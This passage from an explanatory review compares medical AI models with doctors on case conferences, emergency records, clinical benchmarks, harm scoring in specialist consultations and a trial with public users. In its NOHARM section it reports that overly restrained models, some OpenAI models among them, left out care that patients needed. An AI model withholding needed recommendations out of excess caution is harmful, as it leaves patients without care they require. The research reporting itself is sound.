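o3 and the older GPT-4o also received the cases piece by piece, in the order events happened to the patient. After the first piece, the right disease was on o3's list in 27% of cases and on GPT-4o's in 24%. By the fifth piece, o3's accuracy had risen by 28 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 15. So most of o3's lead came from making better use of the later information.

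Buckley and colleagues compared a model with the experts who present at the conferences by building Dr. CaBot, a system around o3 that searches medical abstracts and writes conference-style discussions. Five internists read pairs of discussions, one by CaBot and one by the original expert, and correctly identified the author of 16 texts out of 62. Random guessing would have been right about half the time, so the internists apparently noticed a difference and usually mistook CaBot's text for the expert's, although Buckley and colleagues conclude that doctors can't tell the two apart. The internists also gave CaBot higher marks for quality, but these marks reflect how well a discussion is argued, and a well-argued discussion can still reach the wrong diagnosis.

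### Patients from an emergency department

Published case conferences are polished, so Brodeur and colleagues also used the records of 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, as they stood at three points in the visit. OpenAI's o1 and two senior internists each listed up to five diagnoses at each point. Two other senior internists marked the lists without knowing their source. The table shows the share of lists that contained the exact diagnosis or something very close to it.

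| Point in the visit | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

When patients arrived, o1 correctly diagnosed nine more of them than the better of the two doctors did. By admission, its lead had shrunk to two patients, and the differences were no longer statistically significant. If the model had depended on someone else to gather and arrange the findings, it should have done best relative to the doctors at admission.

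The two markers gave the same score only 54% of the time, so any single mark is unreliable. But they could rarely tell whether a list came from a person or a model, and random disagreement probably wouldn't have favoured o1. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a case in which o1 picked out a history of lupus from a patient's records and correctly suggested that the disease had inflamed the heart.

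The press release said the model had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objects that the task was to write a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time or manage patients. Brodeur and colleagues largely agree. Emergency doctors often need to decide how urgent a case is, what to do immediately and where the patient should go next, and they can do this well without naming the disease. The two doctors in the comparison were internists, not emergency specialists.

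### Asking for one finding at a time

In all of these experiments, somebody else had decided which questions to ask the patient and which tests to run. Nori and colleagues at Microsoft wanted the model to decide. They converted 304 conferences into a benchmark called SDBench, in which the player (a doctor or a model) starts with two or three sentences about the patient. One case opens with a 52-year-old man in Argentina who has a fever, failing lungs and a high concentration of red blood cells. The player can then ask questions, order tests, or give a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

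A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and answers each request. It refuses vague requests and doesn't interpret results. If the player orders a test that the original patient never had, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. At first it replied "Not Available", but players could infer from this that they were on the wrong track. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

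A third model marks the final answer from 1 to 5. A mark of 4 or more counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same as with the correct diagnosis. Physicians also marked 112 of the answers and disagreed with the model on five, four of which it had marked too strictly.

Each case also keeps a running bill, since without one a player could order every available test and wait for an abnormal result. Consecutive questions count as one visit, which costs $300, and tests are priced at what a large American health system charged in 2023. A player who asks about travel and diet, orders a $100 blood test, asks more questions and then orders a $900 scan is charged $600 for two visits and $1,000 for tests.

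Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, has one language model act as a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases. The second picks the tests that would best distinguish between them. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to tests that aren't worth their cost, and the fifth checks the others' work for consistency. The panel debates again after each round of test results.

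In the hand-sanitiser case, o3 on its own pursued the antibiotic theory, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, and reached the wrong diagnosis for $3,431. With MAI-DxO, the same model considered poisons that a patient might find in a hospital, asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and confirmed the correct diagnosis for $795.

In October 2026, *Science* published a later version of the study that used GPT-5 as the underlying model. The doctors' accuracy figures below are from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), and the other figures are from 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news article about the paper.

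| Player | Accuracy on the 304 conferences | Average bill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| MAI-DxO | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |
| Doctors with textbooks and online references | 36% | $4,725 |
| Doctors without references | 22% | |

The panel of five accounted for little of the lead over doctors. GPT-5 alone scored 43 points higher than the doctors who had references, and the panel added about four points, or 13 cases. The panel had a larger effect on cost, which fell by about a third, and by almost three quarters with a budget.

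The new version also included 325 more typical cases from an emergency department. MAI-DxO diagnosed 80% of these correctly and the doctors 47%.

### Whether pattern matching can explain the scores

These results are the best evidence against the claim that models only match patterns. A model that just named the disease most often associated with the main symptoms should do worst on conference cases. There are no answer choices to eliminate, and a guess is very unlikely to be right when the answer could be any disease. GPT-5 solved nearly four in five cases on SDBench, even though that test also requires a model to work out what information it still needs.

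One patient in the Microsoft study had been falling for months, with weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. According to 凤凰网, GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disorders and ended with a vague explanation involving several causes. With MAI-DxO, it connected the gum and tooth problems with an old gastric bypass operation and a diet with little fruit, and ordered a vitamin C test. The patient had scurvy. Both attempts used the same model, so GPT-5 had the relevant knowledge each time. Models evidently do fixate on familiar patterns, as Chen and colleagues' altered cases also suggest, but in this case a different set of instructions was enough to overcome the problem.

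A model that has read thousands of case reports may have learned the pattern for scurvy after a gastric bypass as well as the pattern for nerve disease. This more modest version of the claim is harder to refute. But experienced doctors also rely on learned patterns, and whether a model is matching patterns or reasoning matters to a patient mainly when the combination of findings is new to the model.

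A model could also score well on the conference cases and poorly on MedEinst. Conference cases are strange from the start, so any reader is alert to an unusual answer, but MedEinst's altered cases give no such warning.

### Which doctors, and what they could look up

Microsoft's first comparison group was 21 doctors from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years of experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They averaged 20%, and the best scored 41%. They spent about 12 minutes on each case and weren't allowed to use search engines or other online sources, because the conferences and their answers are on the internet.

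*AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) criticises these conditions as artificial because a doctor with a baffling patient would normally open a textbook or call a colleague. In the later version of the study, access to references raised the doctors' score from 22% to 36%, which supports the criticism, but they were still 47 points behind MAI-DxO.

Nobody has measured how much of that gap specialists would close. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that a primary care doctor who suspects an unusual cancer refers the patient to an oncologist and isn't expected to finish the diagnosis alone. They ask whether a model should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital. The answer depends on where the model will be used. The generalist's score is the relevant one for a remote clinic with one generalist, but in a teaching hospital the model would have to improve on what the generalist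 and the specialists achieve together, and SDBench had no such teams.

Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview with larger groups of doctors, but on very few cases. On five cases about managing a patient's care, the model's median score was 89%, against 34% for doctors with conventional resources. On six diagnostic cases, it scored 97% and the doctors scored 74%. The diagnostic difference was not statistically significant, even with 119 answers from 25 doctors, because there were only six cases.

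Brodeur and colleagues measured what share of the diseases that a doctor must not miss appeared on the model's first list of possible diagnoses for 18 teaching cases. The model's median was 92%, not significantly higher than that of senior doctors or trainees.

### Public cases and prepared findings

Contamination probably explains little of the models' performance, even though some of the cases had been in print for years. o1-preview's list included the right diagnosis in 79.8% of the conferences published before its training data ended and in 73.5% of the later ones. Those percentages imply 109 earlier cases and 34 later ones, so the 6-point difference has a margin of error of about 17 points, and this check alone could miss a sizeable effect. But the AI systems in Nori and colleagues' experiment did slightly better on the 56 newest cases, most of which appeared after the models' training,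 than on the full set. The six diagnostic cases on which o1-preview scored 97% have never been public.

A more serious limit is that clinicians had already selected the findings. Buckley and colleagues call the conferences highly curated and dense with information. SDBench reduces this help by hiding each finding until the player asks for it, but the gatekeeper still answers in clinical language. A real patient with weak legs might say only that stairs have become tiring, and might not think to mention an operation from ten years ago.

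Buckley and colleagues deleted the normal findings from the conferences, such as a note that the lymph nodes were not swollen. Such notes can be valuable hints because they show which diseases the doctors had in mind. The models' first-choice accuracy fell by only about 2% to 3%, so the models were not relying much on these notes. The experiment kept the abnormal findings, which clinicians had also selected.

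A model's diagnostic accuracy on referral letters can depend greatly on the clinician's preparation. Buckley and colleagues gave CaBot, now running on GPT-5.4, the letters of 72 patients whose doctors had referred them to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American research programme for people with unexplained illnesses. CaBot named the specific disease or gene for 46 patients (64%). However, the reference answer for 46 of the 72 patients was only the network's leading hypothesis, and some letters already mentioned the diagnosis. In a group of 26 letters that didn't mention it, CaBot named the disease or gene in eight (31%). That is still remarkable for patients whose own doctors could not explain their illness, but it is about half the 64% rate.

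All of these comparisons also used mainly written information. On CPC-Bench, CaBot answered 81% of the text questions correctly and 68% of those with images. A doctor at the bedside can see that a patient is grey and sweating, but neither the model nor the doctors in these experiments could.

### Patients with nothing seriously wrong

Every patient in a clinicopathological conference has a condition to diagnose. Nori and colleagues note that SDBench contains no healthy people or people with harmless complaints, so they could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease that isn't there. The emergency records that Brodeur and colleagues used have a similar gap. All 76 patients had an admission record, so the sample left out everyone the doctors sent home.

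This matters because the meaning of a positive result depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a model detects a disease in 90% of the people who have it (its sensitivity) and wrongly reports it in 5% of the people who don't (its false-positive rate). If a share $p$ of patients have the disease, the share of the model's positive calls that are right is

$$\frac{0.90\,p}{0.90\,p+0.05\,(1-p)}.$$

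For 100,000 patients, this gives:

| Patients with the disease | Correct positive calls | False positive calls | Positive calls that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (1 in 2) | 45,000 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 5,000 (1 in 20) | 4,500 | 4,750 | 49% |
| 100 (1 in 1,000) | 90 | 4,995 | 2% |

The model performs equally well in every row. In the last row, false alarms far outnumber correct ones because there are 999 people without the disease for each person who has it. A hospital that tested the model on a balanced set of cases would see the 95% and might reasonably trust it, but a family doctor who used it to screen every patient for the same disease would find that 98 of every 100 alarms were false.

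An accuracy of 83% on the conferences is closer to a sensitivity than to the last column of the table. A participant can raise it by suspecting rare diseases quickly, and the only penalty is the price of extra tests. That price excludes the risk of a biopsy and weeks of worry about a cancer the patient doesn't have. Generalists tend to favor common diseases instead, which works well in their own clinics but badly on cases chosen for being unusual.

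Part of the doctors' deficit on the conference cases may therefore come from habits that work well in other settings. The emergency cases fit this idea. When the cases became more typical, the doctors' score rose from 36% to 47% while MAI-DxO's hardly changed, so the gap shrank from 47 points to 33. Habit probably doesn't explain all of the remaining gap, which is still large.

Doctors seldom act on one positive result. If everyone with a positive call in the last row has a second test that is just as accurate and makes its errors independently, 81 of the 90 people with the disease test positive again, as do about 250 of the 4,995 without it. About 24% of the people who test positive twice have the disease, and after a third such test, 85% of those who are still positive have it. Working step by step, as MAI-DxO does, is therefore a sensible response to the problem, although it means that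 nearly 5,000 healthy people have a second test.

A model could also consider how rare a disease is before warning someone about it. Brodeur and colleagues asked o1-preview to estimate the probability of a disease before and after a test result in five primary care cases, which 553 practitioners had also answered. Its estimates were about as good as GPT-4's, perhaps slightly better, and the practitioners' estimates varied far more. The model can therefore reason about base rates when asked for a probability, but a set of conference cases can't test whether it does so when someone simply describes a headache.

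Testing a model's false-positive rate for a rare disease would take many people without the disease. If one person in 1,000 has it, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.09%, or one false alarm in every 1,100 people without the disease, for half of the alarms to be right. A perfect score on 100 cases is still consistent with a 3% error rate. By the same reasoning, researchers would need to see no false alarms in about 3,300 people without the disease to be confident that the false-positive rate was as low as 0.09%.

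## Performance on clinical records and doctors' own questions

Unlike most of the cases described so far, ordinary medical records are confusing without anyone intending it. A note may list ten normal results for each one that matters, lack information the doctor forgot to ask for, and use "MS" to mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulphate, depending on who wrote it.

If exam questions measure an ability that doctors need, the models that lead on exams should also lead on clinical records and doctors' own questions. The results so far are mixed. In Alaa and colleagues' experiment, models' exam rankings did not match their rankings on hospital notes. Models also struggled with pairs of similar intensive-care patients, but o1 did better than two internists on emergency-department records.

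### Tasks from hospitals and clinics

*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks from 59 collections of clinical text in nine languages. Sixty-eight of the tasks use hospital notes or case reports, and 19 use online consultations between patients and doctors. The tasks include picking out the symptoms in a note, deciding how urgently a patient needs care, summarising a record and assigning a billing code.

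In a 2026 study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest score when models got only instructions, with 44.8 out of 100. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o both scored 44.2. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) contrasts the 44.8 with exam scores of up to 92 and reports that even the best model handled fewer than half of the tasks.

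The score of 45 is an average over 87 tasks, not the percentage of tasks passed. A model that scored 45 on every task would get about the same result as one that scored 90 on half of them and zero on the rest. The score is also hard to compare with an exam score. A candidate can get 100 on an exam by picking the right letters, but two good doctors would rarely write the same summary of a record. Only doctors' scores on the same tasks could show how many of the remaining 55 points are attainable.

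Some of those points had little to do with medicine. When Wu and colleagues added five solved examples of each task to the instructions, 91 of the 95 models improved, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 43.8 to 55.5, the best result in the study. Five randomly chosen examples show a model which labels to use and how much detail to give, but they can't teach it much medicine. Telling the models to reason step by step helped only 11, and only slightly.

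Extra medical training often lowered scores. Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical scored 20.2, while the general version scored 29.0. The medical models also tended to improve the most when given the solved examples, so their training may have left them less able to follow unfamiliar instructions. This fits Griot and colleagues' finding that such training can teach exam technique.

Models' scores can drop a lot without changing their ranking much, so researchers have to compare rankings to find out whether exam scores are a good way to choose models. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026) tested 23 models on questions about hospital discharge summaries, with and without answer options. On questions about the content of the notes, all 23 scored lower without options, but the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.88.

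### How well MedQA predicts other results

In *Questioning Our Questions*, Kim and Yoon (2025) collected 702 results for 85 models from 168 published studies, each of which had tested at least three models on a clinical task. They compared these results with the same models' scores on standard benchmarks. MedQA was the best predictor of the clinical results, with an average rank correlation of 0.59. Its average correlation with other medical question sets was 0.81.

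The typical study in this collection compared only three or four models. With three models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5, so an average of 0.59 means that the MedQA ranking is usually roughly right, with about one pair of neighbours swapped.

MedQA scores predicted models' results best on treatment, diagnosis and medical knowledge. They were much worse at predicting how well models communicate with patients, manage their overall care and extract information from text.

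Even the 0.59 is probably too favourable to MedQA. Kim and Yoon describe the results as real-world clinical performance, but 39% came from quizzes and board exams, and another 39% from vignettes. Two thirds were scores on multiple-choice questions. MedQA scores predicted the board-exam results well, but predicted the results on vignettes and patients' common questions much less well. Kim and Yoon also estimated about 42% of the medical benchmark scores, which were missing, from the scores they had.

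The correlation also does not show that medical knowledge explains the clinical results. GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, predicted those results almost as well as MedQA did, with a correlation of 0.54. A set of programming exercises reached 0.52. Models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so almost any demanding test will separate strong models from weak ones, but a hospital choosing between two leading models needs more information than that.

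### General chatbots against tools for doctors

Doctors can also choose between general chatbots and products built for doctors. Vishwanath and colleagues compared the two in a study whose final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. The clinical products were OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, a chatbot from the publisher of a widely used medical reference. Both look up medical sources before answering.

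The systems answered 500 MedQA questions, 500 HealthBench questions and 100 real queries that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had typed into its internal version of GPT. Twelve physicians marked the answers to the real queries without knowing which system had written them. Each answer was marked by three physicians, who scored its correctness, completeness, safety and clarity from 1 to 4. The first two score columns below come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, and the last comes from the study's *Peer Review File*.

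| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | | | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The five systems that took all three tests rank in the same order on MedQA and the real queries. HealthBench differs only in putting GPT-5.2 ahead of Gemini. This agreement offers only limited support for exam questions, because the three general models were statistically tied on the real queries and their order there may be luck. All three clearly beat both clinical tools, but a random ranking would put the same three on top one time in ten.

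MedQA scores were also a poor guide to how strongly physicians preferred one model's answers to another's. Claude got three more of the 500 exam questions right than OpenEvidence did, yet the physicians clearly preferred Claude's answers. Gemini's lead over Claude on MedQA was twelve times as large, but the physicians saw little difference between their answers.

The physicians often disagreed about individual answers, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.10 and 0.20, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. However, most disagreements were by a single point, and averaging 300 scores for each system on each criterion removes much of the noise. All twelve physicians also ranked the general models above the clinical tools.

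OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, with 2.84. Vishwanath and colleagues suggest that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge, but clarity probably isn't the whole explanation. If the four criteria count equally, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the other three, still below the general models' overall scores. In written comments on low-scoring answers, physicians also noted missing safety-critical information 12 times for OpenEvidence and two to four times for each general model. These counts are only a rough guide, because the comments were optional and the researchers sorted them into categories afterwards.

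### An OpenAI benchmark for an OpenAI model

In the first version of the study, OpenAI's GPT-5 came first on HealthBench with 97%. OpenAI had also created HealthBench, and its GPT-4.1 was the only grader. One of the journal's reviewers called this "epistemic circularity". The reviewer argued that OpenAI's ideas about a good answer had shaped the benchmark, the grader and the winning model, even if GPT-5 had never seen the questions. The reviewer also objected that both benchmarks were public and that no physician had checked the results.

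Vishwanath and colleagues responded by adding the real queries, which had never been public, and the blinded physicians. They also replaced GPT-4.1 as judge with a panel of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, deciding by majority vote. The reviewer agreed this was an improvement but noted that some circularity remained, since all three judges were also among the models being tested. The final version treats the physicians' marks as the main evidence and HealthBench as supplementary.

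OpenAI's model still led under the new panel, with GPT-5.2 almost 9 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Under the old grader, GPT-5 had led Gemini 3 Pro by 6.5 points. Favouritism by a single grader therefore can't easily explain the lead, but OpenAI's influence on the questions and rubrics still could. The physicians supported the study's main claim, that the general models outperform the clinical tools, but did not support GPT's lead over Gemini.

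### Whose questions count as real

*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction of the study. The company accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying they had asked for access to its system to build a competing product. Eric Oermann, one of the study's senior researchers, replied that the team had disclosed its relevant interests and stood by the results.

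A second study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), soon reached the opposite conclusion. It used 620 questions that physicians in 30 specialties had submitted to OpenEvidence. In blinded comparisons, 149 physicians judged OpenEvidence's answers against those of Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. OpenEvidence came first on all five criteria, including accuracy, and its share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 25 to 39 percentage points. According to Spichak, OpenEvidence helped develop and carry out the data collection and paid the physicians, although none of the researchers worked for the company.

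The company's involvement is a reason for caution, but both results could be right. Each study took its questions from users of one kind of system, and that kind of system performed better. Doctors learn what each tool is good at and ask it the questions it handles well. Adam Rodman, a physician who took no part in the NYU study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. The hundred queries to a general chatbot and the 620 to a medical search tool may therefore be quite different samples of what doctors want to know.

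The studies also used different criteria. Two of the second study's five criteria, source quality and how easily a doctor could verify the answer, favour a tool designed to provide references. The NYU study didn't assess citations, and its marks for clarity may have favoured fluent general chatbots. A fair test would mix questions from both kinds of system and have an independent group mark the answers on all of these criteria.

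### Why accuracy is a poor measure of safety

Two models can be equally accurate even if only one makes an error that might kill someone. Suppose each answers 95 of 100 clinical questions correctly. The first model's five errors are all about how soon to repeat a routine blood test, but one of the second model's errors is a tenfold overdose of insulin.

Measures of accuracy can also miss harm caused by what an answer leaves out. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has the worst headache of her life and that it came on within seconds. She may be bleeding around the brain, so the chatbot should tell her to go to hospital. If it only explained migraine treatment, it would fail her even if every statement were true. A multiple-choice exam can't detect this error when the right action is one of the options.

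The physicians in the NYU study could flag answers as harmful, and how often they did so did not differ significantly between the systems. But with only 100 queries, the study could easily have missed a difference in rare, dangerous advice. Of the physicians' comments on low-scoring answers across all six systems, 33 mentioned missing safety-critical information and 20 mentioned a factual error.

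### Grading harm in specialist consultations

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) measured harm directly in *First, do NOHARM*. The group was mainly from Stanford and Harvard, and the Wu who led it is not the Wu of the BRIDGE study. They started with 16,399 electronic consultations in which primary care doctors at Stanford had asked specialists about a patient, and selected 100, ten from each of ten specialties. The cases keep much of the uncertainty of real practice, although reviewers made minor changes or filled in missing details in 61% of them.

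The researchers listed possible actions for each case, 4,249 in all, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or sending the patient to an emergency department. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action on a nine-point scale. They judged whether its benefits outweighed its harms, and how badly the patient could suffer if a doctor wrongly took or omitted it. An error counted as severe only if all three raters agreed, so the counts of severe harm are conservative.

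For each case, the Safety score combines $m$ mild, $d$ moderate and $s$ severe errors:

$$\text{Safety}=1-\frac{\min(25,\;m+5d+25s)}{25}.$$

An answer with five mild errors and two moderate ones scores 1 − 15/25, or 40%, while an answer with a single severe error scores 0%. A simple count of errors would rank the second answer higher.

Across 31 models, the share of cases with at least one severe error ranged from about 9% to 22%. For comparison, Wu and colleagues scored an imaginary adviser who reassured every patient and recommended nothing else, and who made a severe error in about 29% of cases. They conclude that doing nothing was more harmful than following any of the models. This holds for the number of patients affected, but not for the total number of severe errors. The two worst models made about 40 severe errors each, compared with the adviser's 29, but these were concentrated in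 fewer patients.

### Harm from leaving things out

Omissions accounted for 76.6% of the severe errors and 50.2% of all harmful errors. Models more often failed to recommend an important test or follow-up visit than proposed something dangerous. The lists of actions partly explain this, since omissions would make up 63.9% of severe errors for a program that chose actions at random, but the models' share is still clearly higher.

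The true number of omissions could be larger. The researchers built the lists from actions that eight language models suggested, and physicians then checked those actions for plausibility. If all eight models left out an important action, it may not be on the lists, and omitting it would not count against any model.

A cautious model can therefore be dangerous. Wu and colleagues use the term "Restraint" for a model's tendency to recommend clearly appropriate actions and avoid debatable ones. Safety was highest at moderate levels of Restraint. Models with very little recommended too much, while those with a great deal left out care that patients needed. OpenAI's models tended to leave out needed care. GPT-5 gave safer advice when told to maximise benefit and minimise harm than when told to avoid harm "at all costs" and normally give no more than five recommendations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which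 had less Restraint to begin with, gave safer advice under the stricter instructions.

*IatroBench* (2026) scores harm from omission separately, on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 is the worst. On one question about harm reduction (making a risky activity less dangerous), GPT-5.2 scored 4, while four of the other five models scored 1. One question can't establish a general weakness, but a test that penalised only false statements could have missed this problem.

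### Which benchmarks predict safe advice

Wu and colleagues compared the models' NOHARM results with their scores on five other benchmarks. Safety was significantly correlated with only two: GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions (a correlation of 0.61), and LMArena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes (0.64). Each correlation accounts for only about 40% of the variation in Safety between models.

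MedQA, the only medical benchmark of the five, was not significantly correlated with Safety. It was correlated with Restraint (0.51), but high Restraint does not guarantee safe advice. No benchmark predicted Completeness, the share of cases in which a model recommended every action whose omission would cause at least moderate harm. The comparison included at most 31 models, so it could have missed a weak link between MedQA and Safety. But the lack of a significant correlation fits Kim and Yoon's finding that MedQA predicts knowledge and diagnosis better than overall patient management.

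NOHARM also gives less reason than the NYU study to prefer general models to clinical tools. LiSA, a clinical search tool from the medical publisher AMBOSS, was among the five systems with the fewest cases of severe harm, and the differences between those five were not statistically significant. It had the highest Completeness of all the systems, at 67.1%, but still missed at least one important action in a third of the cases. A later version of the study reports that clinical search tools were more robust than general models when the researchers altered the cases.

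### Doctors on the same consultations

Ten internists answered 30 of the NOHARM cases, with three doctors on each case. They could search the web and consult medical references but could not use AI. On Safety, the best model scored 9.7 points higher than the doctors, and the weakest models scored 19.2 points lower. The average model scored 15.6 points higher than the doctors on Completeness and about the same on Restraint.

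Models that recommended more actions per case did not make significantly fewer harmful errors. There is therefore little reason to think that the models did better than the doctors just by listing more actions, though a doctor writing to a colleague may leave out what seems obvious. As in Nori and colleagues' study, however, the doctors were generalists answering questions that specialists normally answer.

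## Trials with patients and doctors using the models

In the NOHARM consultations, the model read a case that a doctor had written up, and the researchers scored its advice as if someone would follow it exactly. But a person who asks a chatbot about a headache chooses what to mention and which parts of the reply to believe, and a doctor may overlook a good suggestion or accept a bad one. Tests without users don't measure the effects of these choices and errors, so some researchers have run trials in which people make the decisions with a model's help.

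### Members of the public with a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine that they had the symptoms in a written scenario. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Participants had to choose the health service they needed, called the disposition, from five options ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They also had to name the medical conditions that had led them to that choice.

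Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best disposition for each. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. A participant got credit for naming any condition on the four doctors' combined list.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of three models: GPT-4o, Llama 3, and Command R+, which searches the internet before answering. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

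The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using the models, which puts its success rate at somewhat under half. It was also more likely to name one of the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags.

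The models chose the best disposition 56.3% of the time on their own, and people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time. The users' rate was about the same as the control group's and better than the 20% expected from guessing. Every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

Part of the fall from 94.9% may come from the scoring, which didn't penalize wrong conditions. A model that lists many possibilities therefore has a better chance of a match than the participants, who listed 1.33 on average. But the scoring can't explain why the control group did better than the people with chatbots, since the researchers scored both groups in the same way.

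### Where the right answers were lost

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows roughly where the correct answers disappeared.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the scenario | Mentioned one while talking to a user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The models scored 18 to 32 points lower because they were relying on what users told them. The researchers read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 of them the user's first message left out important information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would have asked about.

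Two people given the brain haemorrhage scenario sent GPT-4o similar messages about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the second said that the headache had come on suddenly. The model advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency, but the messages resemble paired cases with a changed decisive detail, and the model did respond to that detail. The advice to lie down was still bad, because a severe headache with a stiff neck needs urgent attention even if it didn't start suddenly, and the model could have asked how it began.

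The models made other mistakes. In two conversations, the model began with a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones as the user gave more details. In two others, it focused on a single unimportant term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one reply, the model recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number to a user in Britain.

A second large loss occurred when users left the right condition out of their final answers after the model had mentioned it. Judging by the table, this happened in roughly half or more of the conversations in which the model mentioned the right condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so users were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. One participant explained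 a choice by writing, "the AI seemed pretty confident".

A case test can't detect this second loss, because it ends when the model gives its answer. It usually can't detect the first one either, because someone with medical training has already selected the information the model needs.

Participants only imagined having the symptoms, though, and the researchers paid them £2.25 each. Someone who really has gallstones knows where it hurts without checking a written description, and has a stronger reason to read the reply carefully. But real patients may also be frightened or confused, and may not know which of their symptoms belong together. We can't tell from the trial which effect is larger. The trial also used only ten scenarios, mostly about common conditions, so it left out a lot of medicine.

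### Whether exam questions or simulated users predict the result

Bean and colleagues also tested whether models' exam scores predict their users' results. They selected 236 MedQA questions that mention the conditions in their scenarios, then compared each model's score on the questions for a scenario with its users' score on that scenario. The models' exam scores were higher than the users' scores in all 30 comparisons for conditions and in 26 of 30 for dispositions. The two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

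This is the most direct check of MedQA against real users described so far, but it could have missed a moderate correlation. Only six of the questions were relevant to the tinnitus scenario and only ten to the brain haemorrhage. By the formula used earlier, a score of 80% on ten questions has a margin of error of about 25 points. Three models are also too few to show whether people do better with a model that scores higher on the exam overall. The comparison does show that a high exam score doesn't guarantee good results in use.

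Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers sometimes use a second language model to simulate the patient. Bean and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o. They gave it a scenario and had it simulate a patient with no medical knowledge in conversations with each of the three models. They ran 300 of these conversations.

The simulated users, all played by GPT-4o, named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the best disposition 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants. Their answers also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated users either all chose the right disposition or all chose a wrong one.

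The simulated results barely predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult. Where simulated users scored 10 points higher on disposition, real users scored only about 2 to 3 points higher, and the estimate was clearly above zero for just one of the three models. Simulated and real scores on relevant conditions showed no relationship. Other tests in which a language model supplies the patient's answers, including SDBench, may have the same problem.

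Models have improved greatly since Bean and colleagues collected their data in autumn 2024. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on benchmarks but consider it unclear whether users would benefit. A model that asked where the pain was and then gave one clear recommendation might avoid much of both losses, but its MedQA score would not show whether it did.

### Missed emergencies in ChatGPT Health

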